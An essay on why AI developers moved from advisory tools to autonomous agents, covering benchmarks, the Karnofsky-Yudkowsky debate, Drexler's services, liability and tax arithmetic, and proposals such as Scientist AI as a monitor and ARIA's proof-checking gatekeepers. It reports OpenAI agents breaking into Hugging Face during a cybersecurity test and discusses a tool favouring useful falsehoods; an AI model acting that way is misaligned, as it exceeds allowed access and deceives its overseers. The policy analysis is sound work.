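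The laboratories themselves routinely delegate work to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes researchers running several coding agents at once. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that the figure in its title measures how long agents ran, not how good their work was. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, equal to 1,150 monthly subscriptions at $20. OpenAI presumably expects a great deal in return for this spending.

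### Benchmarks that reward finishing alone

In October 2023, researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere released SWE-bench, a coding benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and its solution must pass tests it has not seen. At first, the best model solved about 2 per cent of the problems. Laboratories soon advertised their scores on SWE-bench and its successors, and investors noticed them. PitchBook cited Anthropic's lead of 10.6 percentage points over OpenAI on a harder version when assessing how well Anthropic could hold off competitors, though it gave more weight to the number of businesses already using Claude Code.

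A benchmark like this favours agents because it involves no user. A model gets full credit for solving the problem alone and none for asking a good question or explaining the code well enough for a programmer to solve it. A fair test of a tool must measure how well people work with it, as DARPA did when it compared office workers who had different kinds of help with their email. Such a test requires volunteers, time and a control group. METR can in theory run about 1,000 attempts by an agent in a day, though repairs and checks usually extend this to a week or two. A laboratory that wants a score it can improve every week will therefore find it much easier to measure an agent.

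Benchmarks with checkable answers also favour some agents over others, because the same check can both score a model and train it. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that subjects where answers are hard to verify may not have seen the same gain. METR's November tests support this caution. Models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments, but usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

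The agents' success does not depend only on how easily their work can be checked. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, puts their success rate at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that delivers a finished model's answers to users. A computer can test such code fairly well for speed and errors, but writing it is probably harder because one change can affect many parts of a large system.

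### Demand, investors, ambition or feasibility

Technical feasibility best explains when agents began to sell. Adept's investors, like General Magic's in the 1990s, paid for agents before the technology could do the work, and neither company found many buyers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while agents rapidly became able to finish longer jobs. But better models also make better advisers, so feasibility alone cannot explain why the laboratories put so much effort into agents.

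The laboratories' own ambitions explain more of that choice. OpenAI made autonomy part of its definition of AGI in 2018, long before it had an agent to sell. Its goals now include an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In September 2026 it said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days. Anthropic presents a similar aim to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and notes its warning that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A laboratory with this aim has reason to build coding agents even if no customer asks for them.

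AI may already be speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

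Customer demand explains why coding agents became a large business so quickly. Programmers are expensive, their employers already buy software by the month, and tests catch many of an agent's mistakes before they do any harm. Similarly, the Navy's planners at Pearl Harbor had accepted an expert system because they had time to check its work.

The influence of investors is harder to separate from customer demand. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due within a year. At its third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, less than the first year's payments. To meet these commitments, it needs customers who will pay for hours of work by a machine, because $20 chat subscriptions will not be enough. But Anthropic was already short of computing capacity when it reported the commitments, and it expects the long contracts to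 replace more expensive short-term capacity. The pressure to sell more is therefore partly a result of earlier demand.

If the laboratories had decided to sell only tools, outsiders would still have tried to build agents from them. Auto-GPT's developer needed only paid access to GPT-4 to build one. The reinforcement learning that later made agents dependable cost far more than a scaffold like Auto-GPT, and few organisations besides the large laboratories and their backers could have afforded it.

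## Arguments and proposals for funding tools instead of agents

In 2012 GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, considered recommending donations to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, decided against it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute took for granted that an AGI would be an agent. He argued that people could build a tool instead, and that a tool would be much safer.

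The institute wanted to work out how to give an AGI goals that matched human values before anyone switched one on. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and lets the driver ask for another. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool reports it along with its likely effects and the best alternatives. In most software, programmers can separate these two steps, so they can choose to have the program report the action instead of carrying it out.

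Karnofsky responded to several objections he had already heard. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote itself, and thought this would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of improvements, stop, and leave a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to act in order to collect data. He answered that it could explain what data it wanted and why, and that people could relax their reviews as they gained experience. He took the possibility of a race for power more seriously. But he thought anyone reckless enough to launch an agent to get ahead would probably ignore theories of safe goals too, so the right protection was security that stopped such launches.

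### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "show people a plan" is simple to say in English but hard to program. A planner cannot score every possible action, so programmers must give it a way to decide which ones to consider. They must also decide how much it should explain, since the full reasoning behind a single chess move can run to billions of positions. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, nobody could tell by reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as predicted, so a person's approval would add little protection.

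Programmers would also need a way to score the explanations. A program rewarded when its user's beliefs turn out to be true may favour predictions that come true because somebody reads them. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail could start the run that ruins it. If the program is rewarded for good outcomes instead, it may favour useful falsehoods. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need the same kind of specialists as a safe agent, and much of the same research.

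He also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software gives advice. Cars adjust their fuel mixture, computers reallocate memory and factory robots move parts without a person approving each action.

Later events support parts of both arguments. The first version of ChatGPT had very broad knowledge and almost no ability to act, a combination Karnofsky had thought possible. But programmers who replace "execute" with "report" can also change it back, and developers did roughly that when they connected language models to browsers and command lines.

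### Why agents might outcompete tools

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen expects tools to lose in the market. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, starts from a rule in computing called Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a person's review takes half the time needed for each decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the overall speed:

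1 ÷ 0.5 = 2

If human review takes nine-tenths of the time, a faster computer can speed up the whole process by at most about 11 per cent. The better the software gets, the more it could have done in the time spent waiting for the reviewer.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use chess programs during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. Gwern writes that human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from about 2007.

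Gwern's less familiar argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. An image program that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns little from another picture of a dog, but it could request more pictures of cats. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned the board game Go by predicting moves in records of human games. It became better than any human only after it played against itself and tried positions that were not in the records. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when not to act.

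The argument about speed is convincing for work such as high-frequency trading, where a person cannot keep up. The argument about learning is weaker as a prediction of what companies will sell. Many of the actions it covers are choices made inside a computer, such as which examples to train on or which part of a picture to examine closely. A developer can use all these methods in the laboratory and still sell a tool. A finished AlphaGo, for instance, could recommend moves to a human player.

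### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could become extremely capable and automate its own development without a general agent. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translation or circuit design. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could expand to cover any task without any single system having all the abilities or pursuing a broad goal of its own.

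Drexler gives the example of medical research, where an AGI agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or experiment on people against their will. With separate services, one system could model cells, another could propose experiments and a third could look for flaws in the proposals. People would decide which projects to fund, which trials to allow and which treatments to accept, as the law already requires in many cases. Developers could test each service separately and have competing systems check one another.

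Drexler distinguishes tactical decisions from strategic ones by how quickly they must be made. He expects competition to favour direct AI control of missiles and financial trades, where a delay can mean losing. But strategies develop over months or years, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader could choose from these without falling behind a rival, and could approve rapid responses in advance. The Pilot's Associate and the Navy's planning system of the 1980s differed similarly, since a pilot had seconds to use advice and a fleet planner had hours.

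Some of the services Drexler proposes would be agents with narrow jobs rather than tools. His proposal limits what each system is for more than how much it does on its own. He admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and that people could use the services to build such agents. In 2023 he acknowledged that language models, which do many different jobs within one system, had weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build.

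### When an agent is cheaper

Gwern and Drexler disagree partly about how often a person's review is worth its cost. An invented example makes the choice explicit. A company can buy a tool that drafts a reply to a customer for $1, and a worker then spends $20 worth of time checking it. Or it can buy an agent that writes and sends the reply for $5 but makes a serious mistake 2 per cent of the time. Each mistake causes a loss of *L* dollars. If the worker catches every error, the agent is cheaper when:

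5 + 0.02*L* < 1 + 20

*L* < 16 ÷ 0.02 = $800

The agent's average cost is $7 when a mistake costs $100 to fix, a third of the tool's $21, but the agent's cost rises to $105 when a mistake costs $5,000. A company might therefore use an agent for questions about opening hours and a tool for questions about a customer's mortgage.

The dividing line moves when one of the assumptions changes and the others stay the same.

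| Change | Agent is cheaper when the loss is below |
|---|---|
| None | $800 |
| Higher wages raise the cost of checking to $30 | $1,300 |
| A tax cut on labour reduces the cost of checking to $15 | $550 |
| Clearer answers halve the cost of checking to $10 | $300 |
| The company pays only half of each loss | $1,600 |
| An insurer charges one and a half times the average loss | About $530 |
| The agent's failure rate falls to 0.5 per cent | $3,200 |

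Higher wages favour agents because they make human checking more expensive. Improving the agent affects the result more than any other change in this table, so technical progress may soon cancel out a modest subsidy for tools.

The row on clearer answers suggests that such a funder could usefully pay for research that helps people check answers quickly. For example, a program might show which sentence in a contract supports its advice, so that a lawyer does not have to reread all 80 pages. But if a computer can do the checking, the same research will also make agents more reliable.

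Real workers miss mistakes, especially when the software is usually right. If the tool also makes serious mistakes 2 per cent of the time and the worker misses a quarter of them, 0.5 per cent will get through. The agent then adds only 1.5 percentage points of risk, and the line rises to:

16 ÷ 0.015 ≈ $1,067

### Making the buyer count other people's losses

A company that compares costs in this way will count only the losses it expects to pay for. Suppose that a bad reply costs the company $500 and a customer another $1,500. If the customer cannot recover the money, the agent appears to cost $15 per reply, less than the tool. The full cost, including the customer's, is $45:

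5 + 0.02 × 2,000 = $45

Making the company liable for the whole loss would lead it to choose the tool. Under a negligence rule, the customer would have to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when few outsiders understand how the agent works. Strict liability removes that requirement. A tool's supplier can be liable too, but a worker who approves each answer has a chance to stop the harm, and the law can divide responsibility between the supplier and the worker.

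Insurance turns a rare loss into a regular bill. In this example, a premium that covered the average loss would be $40 per reply, and the company would see the agent's full cost before anything went wrong. An insurer could offer a discount if a person approved risky replies. If the premium were the same with or without approval, the company would lose its reason to pay for checking. Insurers also need a record of past claims to set prices, which is hard to build when developers replace their models every few months.

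Agents have already caused problems for companies other than the one running them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' cybersecurity abilities. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

This incident is good evidence that the developer's bill can leave out part of an agent's cost. It does not show how often commercial agents fail, because it happened in an evaluation. California's claims are still allegations, but if the state wins, developers will have to expect higher costs from similar failures even without a new AI law.

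### The tax difference between workers and software

Taxes also affect the price of human checking. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated effective US tax rates on labour and capital, which allow for deductions. The rate on labour was between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reforms. More generous deductions for the cost of equipment accounted for about half of the decline.

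A simplified example shows how this can lead to too much automation. Suppose that a worker does a job for $100 and software does it for $115, before tax. With a 30 per cent tax on the worker and a 5 per cent tax on the software, the employer pays:

100 × 1.30 = $130 for the worker

115 × 1.05 = $120.75 for the software

The employer saves $9.25 by automating, although the software uses $15 more in resources. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation" because it displaces workers without making production much more efficient.

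They calculated that the best rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. These rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent and reduce the range of automated tasks by a similar proportion. The welfare gain would be small, at 0.38 per cent of consumption. They would add an automation tax of 10.15 per cent if Congress left the existing taxes alone, so that companies automated a task only when doing so reduced costs by more than that. In the example of the customer replies, the agent would have to cost less than $18.87, and the line would fall from $800 to about $690.

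Business groups and think tanks have objected to this kind of proposal. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2020) argued against a related MIT recommendation, saying that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* uses the example of supermarket self-checkouts to argue that Acemoglu and his colleagues leave out the useful work that cashiers can do afterwards. Their model does let workers move to other tasks, but it assumes that problems in the labour market keep employment too low. The disagreement is therefore partly about how easily displaced workers find other jobs, which is an empirical question.

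Congress has since lowered taxes on business equipment, the opposite of an automation tax. A 2025 law again let businesses deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Under the earlier rules, they could have deducted only 40 per cent immediately in 2025 and 20 per cent in 2026. The House Ways and Means Committee's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Fuels America's Economic Growth* (2025) adds that the law made the equipment deduction permanent and let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years.

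A company that buys $1 million of servers and pays the 21 per cent corporate tax rate saves $210,000 in tax at once under the full deduction. Under a 40 per cent deduction, it would have saved $84,000 at once and the rest over later years. The total saving is the same, but getting it earlier makes the investment cheaper. The law brought back much of the tax treatment that had produced the 5 per cent rate.

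None of these tax measures separates tools from agents very well. A data centre gets the same deduction whether its computers advise people or act for them. A company that rents an AI model can usually deduct the fee as an ordinary expense anyway. An automation tax would also distinguish them imperfectly, since a drafting tool that lets one lawyer do the work of three displaces workers, while an agent that monitors a bridge all night may do a job nobody did before.

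### Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks taxes are only one cause of a wider bias towards replacing people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he contrasts automation, which replaces human labour, with augmentation, which lets people do things they could not do before. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. The trap he describes is that workers replaced by machines lose bargaining power and then political influence, until they can no longer change the arrangement.

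He argues that three groups favour automation for different reasons. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers can swap a machine for a worker without redesigning the whole business. Legislators tax labour more heavily than capital. In his example, two companies each make $1 billion in profit with AI, but one employs a thousand people and the other employs nobody. The government may collect the same corporate tax from both, but only the first also generates payroll and income taxes.

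Brynjolfsson also thinks automation is the less ambitious choice. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every existing job, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

Brynjolfsson gives funders a reason to be careful about choosing individual products. He doubts that officials can tell in advance which technologies will help workers and which will replace them, since most do some of both. He prefers broad incentives, such as equal taxes on labour and capital, and benchmarks that reward people and machines for achieving together what neither could do alone. The main coding benchmarks since 2022 have instead rewarded agents for finishing without help. In 2022 he noted that machine learning could not do every task in any of the 950 occupations he and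 his colleagues had studied, which gave employers a practical reason to keep people involved. That reason is weaker now that agents can complete some jobs that take a skilled person a day.

### Scientist AI and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who helped establish deep learning, is trying to build a very capable system that does not act at all. He and his colleagues described the design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate possible explanations for the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true. The other would use all the plausible explanations to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system would not be trained to please people or to achieve results in the world.

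One proposed use is to check the actions of an agent. Suppose that an agent wants to change the settings of a water treatment plant, and the people in charge will accept a 1 per cent risk of harm. The Scientist AI has two theories of how the plant works. It gives the first a probability of 0.7, and under that theory the risk is only 0.5 per cent. It gives the second a probability of 0.3, and under that theory the risk is 20 per cent. The overall risk is:

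0.7 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.0635

This is more than 6 per cent, so the system would block the change. A program that relied only on the more likely theory would have allowed it.

Most real questions have too many possible theories to list, so Bengio's team proposes training neural networks to approximate the calculation. The networks' errors could be largest in unfamiliar situations, where a reliable warning matters most. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not report tests of a working Scientist AI.

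Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to pursue the plan. It began with about $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had discussed tools and agents with Karnofsky in 2011. He had also invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, so he has funded both approaches. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-notice computing in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 170 times LawZero's starting budget.

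With that much less money, LawZero is unlikely to match the large laboratories by training bigger models, but it could still influence them if it finds a method they want to copy. However, a good safety check would make agents fail less often, and by the arithmetic above, more companies would then choose to use them. Bengio's donors may therefore pay for a tool that mainly makes agents safer and more popular.

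### Britain pays for proofs

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder modelled partly on DARPA, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI that openly accepts this outcome. Its aim is to let AI control important systems, such as an electricity grid, within limits that people can verify. The original plan had four steps:

1. Experts and AI systems build a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are uncertain about.
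2. People write down what must not happen, such as an overloaded line or a hospital losing power.
3. An AI system designs a controller and produces a proof that, according to the model, the risk of breaking these rules stays below an agreed limit.
4. A much simpler program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and lets the controller operate only if the proof is correct.

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so proof checking could replace hours of human review with a few minutes of computing, even if nobody understood how the AI system had designed the controller.

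A correct proof may still rest on an incorrect model. If the grid's model omits how an ice storm brings down several lines together, the guarantee will not cover that event. In 2012 Karnofsky quoted a warning about this from cryptography, where researchers have proved systems secure and then discovered that their definition of security was wrong. The method is therefore more promising for machinery that engineers understand well than for a personal agent that deals with people.

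ARIA is funding work to make a narrow agent dependable enough to use, rather than choosing tools over agents. Britain's aviation regulator had a similar effect when it required automatic landing systems to have a tiny failure rate.

### Aguirre's limits on computing and liability

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to stop developers from building some agents. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow developers to keep improving self-driving cars, which lack generality, and chatbots, which lack autonomy.

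Aguirre proposes several measures that would work together:

- Companies would report how much computing they use to train and run large models.
- Governments would cap training at 10<sup>27</sup> calculations per model and cap the computing that runs a model at 10<sup>20</sup> calculations a second.
- Developers of systems with all three dangerous qualities would face strict liability, and an injured person could claim the full amount from any company responsible.
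- Regulators would demand more evidence of safety as systems became more powerful, with lighter rules for narrow or passive ones.

The liability rule favours tools most directly, because a developer could reduce its legal risk by making a product less general or by having a person approve its actions. Investors would then have a reason to ask for those designs before investing. The computing caps are easier to measure but distinguish less well between tools and agents, since a very large model that only answers questions could exceed them while a smaller model running an agent stays under them. More efficient training methods would also let developers train more capable models under the same cap.

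Liability protects poorly against a loss too large for any company to pay. If an agent might cause $100 billion of damage and its developer is worth $1 billion, the developer can lose at most 1 per cent of that amount. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover such a sum. For disasters on that scale, a cap or a licence has a clearer purpose than a right to sue afterwards.

### Can funders keep a tool from becoming an agent?

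Funding tools for safety reasons has a serious problem, because a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by running it in a loop, as Auto-GPT's developer did with GPT-4. A user could do the same with Scientist AI by repeatedly asking it which of 20 possible actions is most likely to make money and then performing that action.

Supporters of funding tools reply that running a model in a loop does not by itself make it a reliable agent, and that a funder can refuse to pay for the further training that does. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can also watch for automated use and close accounts. Neither measure works once somebody has published the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone with enough computing power can then train it further in private. Funding a tool therefore does more to delay its conversion into an agent than to prevent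 it, and the delay is longest when the owner keeps control of the model.

### Rivals and the benefits of delegation

A funder that kept its own tools under control might simply leave the market for agents to competitors. This objection is strong against a single investor, because customers of a laboratory that sells only tools can buy an agent elsewhere. It is weaker against a liability law, which raises the cost of risky agents for every company that sells in the country, including foreign ones. Governments could also buy tools for their own offices, which would guarantee suppliers some income.

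Military rivals are not subject to the same courts. Drexler's distinction between strategic and tactical decisions is somewhat reassuring for a campaign that people plan over several months, but less so when one side's agents force the other to respond in seconds. Only an agreement between the rivals could remove that pressure, and each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

Delegation also has benefits that a general preference for tools would lose. In the customer-reply example, using an agent when a mistake would cost $100 saves $14 per reply, or $14 million over a million replies. People who cannot afford a skilled assistant might gain the most. Gwern makes the point with Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example of a tool, arguing that drivers want to arrive more than they want good directions.

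Supporters of tools can accept this for minor, reversible mistakes and still object to agents where the losses are large or fall on other people. Liability and insurance draw that distinction for each task, but a funder choosing between two research proposals rarely can. A bank's agent could answer questions about opening hours on its own and pass a mortgage application to an employee. But the bank must recognise the risky cases in advance, and an agent with access to email and payments can turn a routine request into a harmful one before anybody has classified it.
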